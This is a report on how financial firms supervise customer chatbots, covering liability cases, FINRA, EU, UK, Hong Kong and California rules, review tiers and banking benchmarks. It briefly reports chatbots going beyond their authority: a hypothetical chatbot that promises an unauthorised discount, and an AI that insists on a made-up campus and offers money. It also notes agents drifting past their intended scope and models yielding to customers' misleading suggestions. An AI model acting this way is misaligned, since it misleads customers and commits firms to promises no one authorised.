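# Human review of AI chatbot conversations in financial services: methods, staffing and where it is most needed

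## What it means to supervise a customer chatbot

A customer chatbot is software that answers a firm's customers in text or speech. Banks, brokers and insurers use chatbots to explain products, look up balances, take complaints and sometimes move money. The firm remains answerable for the results, so it needs employees, called reviewers, to read, approve, correct or take over conversations. Any such arrangement is usually called "human in the loop", a loose term that covers both a reviewer who approves every reply before the customer sees it and one who reads a transcript the following week.

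Reviewers need to look for different things depending on how the chatbot produces its replies and what it can do to a customer's account.

### Menus, language models and agents

Older chatbots follow rules. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 study by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes two types, one with a decision tree that the customer clicks through and one with a database of keywords that trigger preset replies. Employees write those replies in advance, so the bank can check all of them before launch. These chatbots mostly fail by not understanding what the customer needs. One customer who complained to the CFPB had a card payment due that day and expected a late fee, because the virtual assistant went in circles and the customer could not reach anyone to take the payment. Software that recognises a dispute only by certain words can also miss one, which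 matters where the law requires the bank to investigate.

Newer chatbots use a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next words. They handle questions in the customer's own words far better than older chatbots do. But the model composes each reply afresh, so nobody can check all its replies beforehand, and some will be fluent but false. These false replies are usually called "hallucinations". The CFPB warned in 2023 that the statistical methods behind these models were poorly suited to telling correct data from incorrect. Models have improved a great deal since then, and these errors are less common, but they still occur.

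An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, now defines agents as software that can carry out multistep tasks with little or no human involvement. U.S. Bank's Smart Assistant, a rule-based chatbot from 2020, could already transfer money and dispute transactions, but it followed steps set by programmers, whereas an agent works out its own. FINRA worries that agents may drift beyond their intended scope and that one hallucinated error may lead to another. Reviewers may therefore have to check payments as well as messages.

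From here on, "chatbot" means one built on a large language model unless the text names another kind.

### One conversation, from message to log

Suppose a customer asks in the bank's app whether card payments abroad carry a fee. In a typical design, the software searches a database of the bank's own texts, such as fee schedules and frequently asked questions, for relevant passages. It sends these to the language model along with the conversation so far and the bank's standing instructions. The model drafts a reply, a filter may scan the draft for forbidden words or topics, and the customer normally sees the reply within seconds. The software repeats these steps for each new message. When the conversation ends, it stores a log of the messages, their times and, if the bank has set it up well, the passages the model drew on and any action it took on the account.

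A chatbot can give false answers even when its source texts are accurate. This happened in a case that the German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW won in May 2026, and whose judgment it published. Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments, told the court that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's website texts and FAQs, held in a database. Those texts said nothing false about the qualifications of the two doctors who run the company. Yet in April 2025 the chatbot described both doctors as medical specialists in three successive answers, although neither was. The company made two easy fixes, but only after someone outside it had read the answers and it had received a warning letter. It told the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for specialist, and it added a keyword filter to suppress that word in replies.

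Suppose a bank charges 3% for card payments abroad, but its chatbot tells a customer they are free. The customer points to the charge on their statement. The chatbot apologises and promises half off next year's card fee, which no employee has authorised.

Each of these replies breaks a guardrail, which is a limit on what the chatbot may say or do, whether software or people enforce it. The claim about the fee breaks a legal guardrail because consumer law forbids misleading customers about price. The discount breaks a business guardrail because the law lets a bank cut its fees, but this bank's policy reserves that decision for staff. Any reply, action or omission that breaks a guardrail is a breach. Omissions are easy to overlook because a transcript may contain no false statements even when the chatbot never registered a customer's dispute.

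A person can review this conversation at three points. Under pre-send approval, a reviewer must accept or edit each reply before the customer sees it. The customer never reads the false statement that the payments are free, but has to wait for a reviewer before every reply. Under live supervision, a reviewer watches the conversation as it happens and can step in. The false statement has already reached the customer by then, but the reviewer may still correct it before the chatbot offers the discount. In after-the-fact review, a reviewer reads the stored log. Both breaches have already happened, and what remains is to write to the customer, decide whether to honour the offer, and change the instructions so that the next customer gets the right answer. However, the reviewer sees the whole exchange and delays nobody.

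Review before the chatbot acts is much more valuable when the chatbot is an agent that can pay refunds by itself than when it only sends messages. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning is too late to stop a refund from being paid.

Conversations can reach a reviewer through escalation or flagging. Escalation means transferring a conversation from the chatbot to a person, and the software, the customer or a reviewer can trigger it. A flag is a mark that software puts on a conversation it classifies as likely to contain a breach.

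### Why the firm answers for its chatbot

The bank cannot dismiss the false fee statement as the software's mistake. The CFPB took the view that chatbots must comply with the same federal consumer financial laws as the processes they replace, and that firms may be liable when their chatbots do not. General law supports the same conclusion, although the cases so far concern an airline and a beauty clinic rather than a bank. What oversight regulators require is a separate matter.

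The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for CA$1,630.36, applied in time, and got no refund. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay CA$650.88 in damages,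 or CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

The Air Canada case is a weak precedent. It was decided by a small-claims tribunal, whose decisions other courts need not follow, and Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so it may not have been a language model. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, and Air Canada lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A firm that checks its chatbot could at least argue that it had taken such care.

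The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held Aesthetify responsible for its chatbot's false claims. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by statistical calculation, and that no human decided any single answer. The court said this might be true but was irrelevant. Aesthetify had chosen to run the chatbot and set its limits, and the company's easy fix afterwards proved how much control it had. The answers were therefore the company's own commercial conduct. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled similarly in 2021 on software that assembled contracts from a user's inputs. The Hamm judges also rejected the argument that customers know AI makes mistakes, because they thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's. The court could order Aesthetify to stop the false claims without finding it careless, but added that the company would have failed a test of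 care too, because it should have foreseen the question and made sure before launch that the chatbot would answer it correctly. The court did not decide what happens when a customer baits the chatbot with a leading question.

Like the Canadian court, the German court held the company liable, but under a stricter rule. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a law firm's note on the two cases, describes a possible trend towards holding companies strictly liable, in effect, for what their website chatbots tell consumers. That fits Hamm better than *Moffatt*, where liability depended on whether the company had taken reasonable care. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), another law firm's case summary, lists the Hamm judgment as not final in June 2026, with an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice open. DLA Piper knew of no similar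 US decision by that month. California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though evidence on causation, foreseeability and shared fault remains admissible.

A Chinese case went the other way. A user surnamed Liang asked an AI about a university, and it invented a campus. It insisted that the campus existed, promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost in January 2026. According to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news outlet, the court reasoned that an AI has no civil legal status. The law firm Gowling WLG adds that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault, and that they are pragmatic about accuracy. Neither side appealed. The ruling may not protect a bank much, because the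 defendant had developed a general AI system and was not answering its own customers about its own prices. The two cases reached opposite results from the same premise, since the chatbot's lack of separate legal existence made its words the airline's in Canada but helped to defeat the promise in Hangzhou.

That difference matters for the unauthorised discount. Many legal systems recognise apparent authority, a rule that can bind a firm to a promise made on its behalf if the firm's own conduct led a reasonable customer to rely on it. *Moffatt* was not decided on this rule, but *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, an article in a Syracuse University law journal, applies it to customer service chatbots. The firm has given the chatbot its branding and an official service role, so a customer has little reason to check the assurances it offers in conversation. If courts accept the argument, a bank's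 internal rule against discounts will not protect it from a customer who could not have known of the rule, and the bank will owe the discount.

### How widely financial firms use chatbots

Chatbots were common in US banking before banks adopted language models. The CFPB estimated that more than 98 million people, about 37% of the population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and found chatbots at all ten of the largest commercial banks. Bank of America's Erica had handled over a billion interactions by October 2022. Much of the industry used simple rule-based software at the time. Chatbots appealed to banks in large part because they cost less than human agents, by one estimate about $0.70 less per interaction.

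Generative AI, which produces new text or images and includes language models, is spreading quickly from a lower base. According to Almazora, FINRA's December 2026 oversight report showed that 25% of member firms had reported using generative AI tools, twice the share of a year earlier. This figure covers any use, including tools that only employees see, while the 2022 figures count customers who used chatbots of any kind. Only some of the firms that use generative AI let a language model talk to customers, and neither set of figures shows what share do.

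Oversight seems to lag behind use. *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* (Shaw, 2026), an article for financial advisers, reports that few firms have clear policies on human oversight even as they use AI more than ever. Still, in a survey covered by *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem* (Sagalow, 2026), 85% of the investment-adviser firms that responded named AI as a top compliance priority, compared with 37% for cybersecurity.

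### The example bank

Whether a form of review is practical depends on how many conversations the chatbot handles, and banks seldom publish that number. Every calculation in this report therefore uses the same set of numbers for an invented firm, the example bank. These numbers are assumed rather than taken from a real bank, and were chosen to be plausible and easy to work with.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
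|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations a month | 100,000 |
| Conversations with a serious breach | 200 a month |
| Length of a conversation | about 8 minutes |
| Chatbot replies in a conversation | about 7 |
| Time to read one transcript | 3 minutes |
| Review time per reviewer | 120 hours a month |
| Full cost per reviewer | $6,000 a month |

The chatbot's 100,000 conversations a month give reviewers 100,000 transcripts to read afterwards, or about 700,000 replies to check if each one must be approved before it is sent. A reviewer who does nothing but read can get through 2,400 transcripts a month (120 hours at 20 an hour). One conversation in 500 contains a serious breach, so there are 200 a month, and a random sample of 2,400 transcripts would include about five of them.

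The breach rate is the least certain of these assumptions. A real bank can count its conversations and time its reviewers, but it can only learn how often its chatbot commits a breach by having people read a representative sample of the chatbot's replies to customers.

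## What regulators require of human oversight

The phrase "human oversight" covers three obligations that are easy to confuse. A firm may have to review what its chatbot tells customers, let customers reach a person when they ask for one, or involve a person in certain decisions, such as whether to refuse a loan. Meeting one does little to meet the others. For example, a bank that reads every chatbot transcript may still let software refuse loans on its own.

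### Reviewing what a broker's chatbot says

US brokerage firms face some of the most detailed rules on review. FINRA's FAQ B.4, published in May 2024, explains how a firm should supervise a chatbot that writes to investors. Chatbot messages fall under the same rules that already govern letters, emails and advertisements, and the treatment of each message depends on its nature and on how many people receive it.

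The main rule, FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, divides written messages into three categories:

- Correspondence reaches 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 calendar days.
- A retail communication reaches more than 25 retail investors in that time.
- An institutional communication goes only to institutional investors, such as government bodies, other brokerage firms and large employee benefit plans.

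Anyone who is not an institutional investor is a retail investor, even without an account, so the term includes a member of the public who tries the chatbot on a broker's website.

The 25-recipient threshold suits employees, who write either a letter to one client or a brochure for thousands. A chatbot writes to one customer at a time, which suggests its replies are correspondence, but it may explain the same fund to thousands of customers in nearly the same words. FAQ B.4 does not specify how similar two replies must be to count as one communication. If the same substance is enough, common answers quickly exceed the threshold. At the example bank's volume of 100,000 conversations a month, an answer that came up in about one conversation in 3,800 would reach more than 25 people, assuming a different customer each time.

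A firm needs to know the category because a registered principal must approve each retail communication before the firm uses it. A registered principal is an employee who holds a FINRA registration to oversee part of the firm's business. If a chatbot composes new replies and these count as retail communications, a principal would have to approve each one before it is sent.

Two exceptions make the rule much less burdensome. A principal does not have to approve a message in advance if it makes no financial or investment recommendation and does not promote the firm's products or services. FINRA includes general market commentary and factual explanations of retirement accounts in this exception. The other exception is for posts on "an online interactive electronic forum". FAQ B.4 does not settle whether a private chat with a chatbot is such a forum. FINRA has described interactive content as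 a real-time dialogue, which sounds like a chat, but it was discussing social media.

A chatbot can explain how a retirement account works without anyone's prior approval. If it recommends a particular fund to more than 25 retail customers in a month, a principal probably has to approve the message first. Regulation Best Interest, a federal rule on brokers' advice, also applies to a recommendation made to even one retail customer.

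The same content standards apply to all three categories. Every message must be fair and balanced, and the firm may not make false, exaggerated or misleading claims or omit a material fact if the omission would mislead. A broker that classifies its chatbot's replies as correspondence must still meet these standards, because the classification only affects when a person has to review the replies.

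### What risk-based review involves

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* applies to correspondence, as well as to retail communications that fall under either exception. Paragraph (b)(4) requires written procedures for reviewing incoming and outgoing correspondence about the firm's securities business. The procedures must suit the firm's size, structure and customers. A broker therefore has to review what customers write to the chatbot too.

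The review must pick out customer complaints, customers' instructions, messages about funds and securities, and any other subject that FINRA's rules or federal securities law require the firm to review. The firm decides how much more to review according to risk. It need not read every message before it goes out, but if it doesn't, it must train its staff in the procedures, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up to make sure that staff follow them.

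FINRA wrote these provisions for firms whose employees write the messages. Because a chatbot can't be trained in the way a broker who emails clients can, firms that use one presumably have to rely mostly on surveillance. Training then matters mainly for the people who configure the chatbot and read its conversations.

The rule also requires the firm's record to identify the reviewer, the message, the date, and any action the firm took on a significant regulatory issue. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A principal may delegate some of the reading to unregistered employees but remains responsible for it. A broker could therefore have a team of unregistered reviewers read chatbot transcripts, provided that a principal checks their work and can show having done so.

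This leaves a broker free to review much of what its chatbot writes after the fact, and to read only some of the conversations. However, it must be able to defend how it selects them. The chapter *Communications with the Public* in FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists failures that FINRA staff found at member firms. Some firms had reviewed electronic messages without adequate samples or targeted keyword searches. Others had not reviewed messages in languages other than English in which they did business. A language model makes the second failure easy to commit, because it may answer a customer in Spanish or Mandarin even if none of the firm's reviewers can read the reply.

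### Monitoring and agents

FINRA's annual oversight reports also contain suggestions that firms need not follow. The generative AI chapter for 2026, FINRA's *GenAI*, recommends that firms monitor prompts and outputs continuously to confirm that the software still works as expected. That may include storing logs, recording which version of the model the firm used and when, and having people check outputs regularly for errors or bias. Recording the version is sensible because reviewers' findings about an old model may not hold for a new one.

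The same chapter separately advises firms using AI agents to consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to monitor its access to systems and data, and how to track and limit its actions. One worry is that a long chain of steps can be hard to trace afterwards. A reviewer who sees only the messages might not be able to tell why an agent moved a customer's money.

*Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, lists "conversational agents", which include customer chatbots, among the types of agents that brokers are beginning to explore. Ruppert adds that the post creates no new legal requirements.

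The oversight report for 2027 is more concrete. According to Almazora, it suggests that firms give agents narrow access to systems, keep them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, log their activity in detail, and make clear who has the authority to shut them down. A broker that followed this advice would not let its chatbot pay refunds or change a customer's address. It would have much less need for a reviewer who can stop an action in time, but the agent would also be much less useful. The advice does not forbid access to these systems, but a broker that grants it should expect to have to explain its controls.

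### FINRA's proposal to relax prior approval

FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposed to end the general requirement that a principal approve retail communications before use. Each firm would instead write its own procedures for deciding which categories of communication need approval. The notice gives the speed and volume of AI-generated messages as one reason. Another is that firms struggle to apply the current rule to AI because they must first work out how widely a message will spread and whether it promotes anything.

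The proposal lists eight factors for firms to weigh. Several vary between chatbot conversations, such as the complexity of the product, whether the message makes a recommendation, and whether it appears tailored to an individual. A broker might then keep pre-send approval for replies about options trading and drop it for replies about transfer times. For AI-written messages, a firm could also consider the qualifications of the people who validate and review the tool. The content standards would stay the same, and firms that did not approve everything in advance would need training, surveillance and follow-up, much as they do for correspondence now.

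FINRA concedes that the change may reduce oversight of some messages but expects no material loss of protection for investors. Its figures show that prior approval does not guarantee compliance. From 2023 to 2025, its staff examined about 177,000 retail communications that firms were required to file, all of which a principal should already have approved. The staff found that 24% of those filed before first use and 10% of those filed afterwards were not fully compliant, although some faults were only technical. The figures don't include any worse messages that principals stopped.

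The existing rule still applies for now. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and FINRA must file rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* lists no such filing between mid-September and 20 November. The SEC approved an amendment to Rule 2210 in October 2026, but it came from an earlier proposal about performance projections and does not change prior approval.

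### Letting customers reach a person

In AB 1609, the California legislature was concerned more with customers who cannot get past the chatbot than with false answers. *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a June draft, states that chatbots are increasingly common "and everybody hates them". It cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately.

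California's governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the enacted text on GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *AB 1609* (2026), the law covers businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue nationally. It protects individuals whose account address is in California, wherever the business has its headquarters. The law defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", a definition that fits a language model much better than a menu of buttons.

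During regular business hours, a covered firm must give customers a simple way to ask for a person on every platform where it provides customer service. It must then make a good-faith effort either to connect the customer within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. Once an employee answers, the firm must try not to keep the customer waiting more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. It may not present the chatbot as human, and it must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled.

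These obligations are less strict than a fixed 15-minute limit would be. A firm shows good faith if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance, so a single customer who waits 20 minutes does not prove a violation. The law excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and other circumstances beyond the firm's control. Only public prosecutors can enforce it, so customers cannot sue under it. The maximum fine is $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one, so ten violations could cost $95,000. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the maximum as $5,000 per violation, which is correct only for the first.

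Banks, brokers and insurers are not exempt. The California Bankers Association opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the remaining exemptions are for other businesses, including hospitals, certain telephone and water services, and consumer reporting agencies. Consumer reporting agencies include credit bureaus, which hold people's credit histories, but not the lenders that use those histories. Business-to-business lines are also exempt.

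Some financial firms may still avoid the law because of how it defines a service. It covers only services that customers pay for, and it excludes those with a free option that customers can later pay to upgrade. A firm whose trading app has a free basic account and a paid tier might argue that the free account falls outside the law, but this is unresolved. It is also unresolved whether federal banking law overrides this law for nationally chartered banks, which the text does not address.

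When a customer asks for an employee, the bank needs staff who can take over the conversation from the chatbot or call the customer back. The law does not require anyone to read transcripts. Having a reviewer approve or edit the chatbot's replies before they are sent probably would not satisfy the law, because the customer still has not been connected to an employee.

The European Union has a similar right specifically for financial services. Under a 2023 directive on financial contracts concluded at a distance, a consumer who uses a firm's online tools, including chatbots, can ask for a person before signing the contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply the directive from 19 June 2026. It sets no time limit like California's, and it has no revenue threshold, so it also applies to small lenders.

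### Involving a person in decisions

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, covers only uses that the Act classes as high-risk. The two that matter most to financial firms are assessing an individual's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Explaining how a mortgage works does not make a chatbot high-risk, but if it also scores the applicant, the Act's requirements apply to the scoring.

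Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. A separate article requires the bank or insurer that uses the system to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve every credit decision or every chatbot reply.

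The requirements for these uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Act separately requires that people be told when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. That requirement does apply to ordinary customer chatbots, and it kept its original date of August 2026.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if the customer explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it.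 If the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities call for meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, so a nominal signature is not enough. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A bank therefore cannot assume that putting an employee at the end of the process makes the decision a human one.

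Suppose a customer applies for a loan in the bank's chat and software refuses it within seconds. A reviewer who reads the transcript the next day can check whether the chatbot explained the refusal correctly, but that check does not fulfil the customer's rights under Article 22. Those rights require someone who can reconsider the application and grant the loan.

### Britain and Hong Kong

The UK has no equivalent of Article 14 and no rule on how banks must review chatbots. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the main regulator of financial conduct, relies on general rules instead. The most important is the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must avoid causing foreseeable harm, communicate in a way customers can understand, and provide support without unreasonable barriers. A chatbot that misstates a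 fee or keeps a customer from making a complaint could put a firm in breach of the Duty.

The Duty also requires firms to monitor the outcomes their customers get. It does not require them to read transcripts, but a bank that relies heavily on a chatbot would find it hard to show good outcomes without looking at some of its conversations. Under the UK's regime for senior managers, a named individual is responsible for each main area of the business and can face personal sanctions for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The manager responsible for a chatbot therefore has an interest in being able to show who reviewed it and what they found.

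In January 2026 the FCA asked Sheldon Mills, one of its senior officials, to examine how AI could change retail financial services over the longer term. The recommendations in the resulting Mills Review, dated July 2026, bind firms only if the FCA turns them into rules. The FCA has also promised a guide to good and poor practice in the use of AI. Such a guide can show firms how the regulator interprets the Consumer Duty, but it cannot add to their legal obligations.

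The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits significant automated decisions more widely than Article 22 of the EU's GDPR does, but it sets tighter limits on decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records. Customers can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

Hong Kong's regulators come closer to asking for a person in the conversation itself. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the banking regulator, issued a circular on consumer protection and generative AI. It expects banks to keep a "human in the loop" during the early stage of deploying customer-facing applications, so that a person retains control and can make sure the output is accurate and not misleading. Banks should also, as far as practicable, let customers opt out of generative AI and ask for a person to intervene. If banks can't offer an opt-out, they should let customers have the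 result reviewed.

The circular does not specify when the early stage ends or whether a person must approve each reply. A bank could reasonably begin with pre-send approval and relax it as evidence of accuracy builds up. The city's securities regulator was more exact in a November 2024 circular. It treats investment advice, recommendations and research from a language model as high-risk and expects a person to check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user, which amounts to pre-send approval. Both circulars are guidance rather than legislation, but a regulator that licenses a firm can press it to comply.

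### US banks after the 2026 changes

Rules 2210 and 3110 apply to brokers, but US banks have no federal equivalent for their chatbots. To manage the software, many banks looked to guidance on "model risk" that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. The agencies wrote it for quantitative models, such as those that predict loan losses, and asked banks to validate models independently and monitor how they perform.

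In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The new version excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them new and changing quickly. Banks can still use the same methods on chatbots, and many probably will, but the guidance no longer gives examiners a standard for judging the results. Binding requirements still apply to chatbots, so banks must operate safely and soundly and obey consumer law, including specific rules on areas such as credit and disputed payments.

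A US bank with a brokerage arm could therefore run one language model under two regulatory regimes. A principal is responsible for the review of the chatbot's messages when it discusses a mutual fund for the broker, but no comparable federal rule specifies who should read the conversation when it discusses a savings account for the bank.

### Which requirements are binding

The table separates binding rules from guidance and proposals. "Review" means checking what the chatbot says, "access" means letting a customer reach a person, and "decision" means involving a person in a decision about the customer.

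| Source | Obligation | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rules 2210 and 3110 | Review | Prior approval of many promotional messages to more than 25 retail investors; risk-based review of correspondence | Binding on US brokers |
| FINRA oversight reports | Review | Monitoring of prompts and outputs; limits on agents | Guidance |
| FINRA Notice 26-14 | Review | Firms choose which retail messages need prior approval | Proposal |
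| California AB 1609 | Access | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment within one business day | Binding from 1 January 2027 on firms above $500 million in revenue |
| EU directive on distance financial contracts | Access | A person on request before the contract, and sometimes after | Binding through national law |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Decision | People able to oversee and override credit scoring and life and health insurance pricing | Due to apply from 2 December 2027 |
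| GDPR, Article 22 | Decision | Human intervention in significant automated decisions | Binding |
| UK Consumer Duty and senior managers regime | Review and access, indirectly | Good outcomes, monitoring, and a named manager who answers for failures | Binding, with no set form of review |
| Hong Kong Monetary Authority circular | Review and access | A human in the loop in the early stage; an opt-out where practicable | Guidance |
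| US bank regulators' model risk guidance | None for chatbots | Generative AI and agents are out of scope | Guidance |

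## Which financial conversations most need a person

A bank usually has to decide for itself which types of chatbot conversation need a person, and when, although rules settle the matter for some, such as a broker's promotional messages. If the bank holds every reply for a reviewer, customers who only want a balance will give up waiting. If it reads only a random sample afterward, it will miss most of the customers whom a fraudster is robbing at the time of the chat.

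### Ranking conversations by type

Four questions are enough to sort most types:

- How bad is the harm if the chatbot gets it wrong?
- Can the bank undo that harm if it learns of the mistake the next day?
- Can the customer's words start a legal clock, meaning a deadline by which the firm must investigate, answer or pay?
- How likely is the chatbot to err?

The severity of the potential harm determines whether a reviewer needs to look at a conversation at all. If the bank can't undo the harm, the reviewer must look before the reply goes out. Any legal deadline limits how long a later review can wait, and the chance of error mostly affects how many conversations to read. Because these factors bear on different choices, scoring each from one to five and adding up the scores would lose information.

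| Tier | Which conversations | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm that is hard to undo | Approves the reply or takes over before the chatbot gives a substantive answer or acts |
| 2 | Serious harm that the bank can still undo the next day, or a possible legal clock | Reads every conversation by the end of the next business day |
| 3 | Everything else | Reads a sample |

The example bank treats harm as serious if a customer could lose more than $500, or could lose credit, insurance cover or a legal right. The $500 threshold is arbitrary, and a bank whose customers have little saved should choose a lower one.

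The bank can then move a type of conversation between Tiers 2 and 3 based on evidence about errors. If reviewers have read several hundred conversations about disputed payments and found that the chatbot registers nearly every dispute, the bank can reasonably start reading only a sample of these conversations. It should go back to reading them all when it changes the model. This doesn't apply to Tier 1, because even a low error rate does serious harm when the bank can't reverse the result.

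Customers can raise several subjects in one conversation, so a conversation belongs in the highest tier that any of its messages reaches. The upper tiers also have to stay small. One reviewer at the example bank can read 2,400 transcripts a month, so if Tier 2 included a tenth of the bank's 100,000 conversations, reading them would require more than four reviewers.

### How often chatbots err on banking tasks

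Before a bank launches a chatbot, it has no transcripts of its own to learn from, so it has to rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots on 97 customer-support tasks at an imaginary bank with 698 internal documents. The chatbot must find the right policy, talk to a simulated customer and leave the bank's records in exactly the right state. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the chatbot to freeze a card, but the bank's policy requires it to cancel the card. The best model in March 2026 completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when models were given the documents they needed, the best score was only 39.7%, so much of the difficulty lay in applying the policies rather than finding them.

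Scores have since doubled. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking on this test, ranked Qwen3.8 Max first at the start of December 2026, with 51.3%. The original tasks needed 18.6 documents and 9.5 database lookups or changes on average, far more than most customers' requests do, so this score does not mean that a good chatbot gets half of all balance questions wrong. The result suggests that a bank should be more wary of requests with many steps than of simple questions. Banking also seems harder than other kinds of customer service, since Sierra, the company that developed the test, reports that leading models routinely score above 80% on its older airline, retail and telecom tasks.

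Chatbots also tend to go along with customers who propose the wrong solution. In *XYEval* (2026), GPT-5.5's completion rate on simulated airline-support tasks fell from 90% to 52% when the customer made a misleading suggestion, and Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 86% to 64%. The effect was much smaller in telecom support, and none of the tasks involved a bank. But bank customers often have their own idea of what they need, like the customer who asks for a freeze when they need a cancellation.

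### Disputed and unauthorised payments

Suppose a customer writes that they don't recognise an $84 debit from Tuesday, and the chatbot replies, "That went to a shop you've used before, so it looks valid. Anything else?" The customer has probably reported an error under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers to and from consumer accounts. The bank now has a duty to investigate, but no one at the bank knows about it.

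Customers can trigger this duty easily. The CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors* allows a customer to report an error orally or in writing. The customer must give enough information to identify the account and say why they believe there is an error, with its type, date and amount if possible. The bank must generally receive the report within 60 days of sending the first statement that shows the error.

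The bank then has 10 business days to determine whether an error occurred. It may take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the disputed amount within the first 10 business days, and some transactions and new accounts have longer limits. It may ask for a signed statement, but it can't delay the investigation until the statement arrives.

A routine balance inquiry does not start the bank's deadline for resolving an error, and neither does asking whether a deposit has arrived, unless the customer asserts an error. "Has my pay come in?" is an ordinary question, but "My employer paid me on Friday and you've lost it" probably counts as a report. A bank may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address, provided it has reasonable procedures for referring customers who report them elsewhere. A chatbot can therefore satisfy the rule by giving the customer the right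 number. The chatbot that called the $84 debit valid did not register the dispute or refer the customer to anyone.

The chatbots that the CFPB studied in 2023 missed disputes that customers worded unexpectedly, and sometimes only repeated the account information being disputed. One customer was told twice in a bank's chat that a dispute would be opened, with conditional credit within 48 hours, and was on a third attempt when they complained. It isn't clear whether software or people made those promises. Other customers described "doom loops", in which the chatbot kept giving unhelpful replies and offered no way to reach a person.

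These findings predate most banks' use of language models, and they rest on individual complaints, which can't show how often the problem occurs. According to its notes, the study imposes no obligations and does not interpret any law. It was still on the CFPB's website in July 2026, although the agency has labelled its press release about the study as archived and possibly outdated. Regulation E, however, binds banks regardless of the study's status.

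A language model is much less likely to miss a dispute because the customer used the wrong word, but it may still handle the dispute badly. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 20 simulated banking tasks each. The models reached the right result, such as a correctly filed dispute, in 132 of the 140 runs, but they also met every requirement the researchers had set for the conversation itself in only 8 runs. For example, a bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported orally must tell the customer so at the time and give the address. If a voice chatbot leaves this out, the customer may not send the confirmation, and the bank may then refuse provisional credit.

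A run failed if the model missed a single item, however minor, and some items came from firms' usual procedures, so the 94% of runs that failed did not necessarily break the law. Software engineers, not lawyers, checked how the researchers had turned regulations into test criteria, and the seven models did not include the strongest available. But the gap is wide enough to matter for reviewers, because anyone who checked only that the chatbot filed the dispute would have passed nearly every run.

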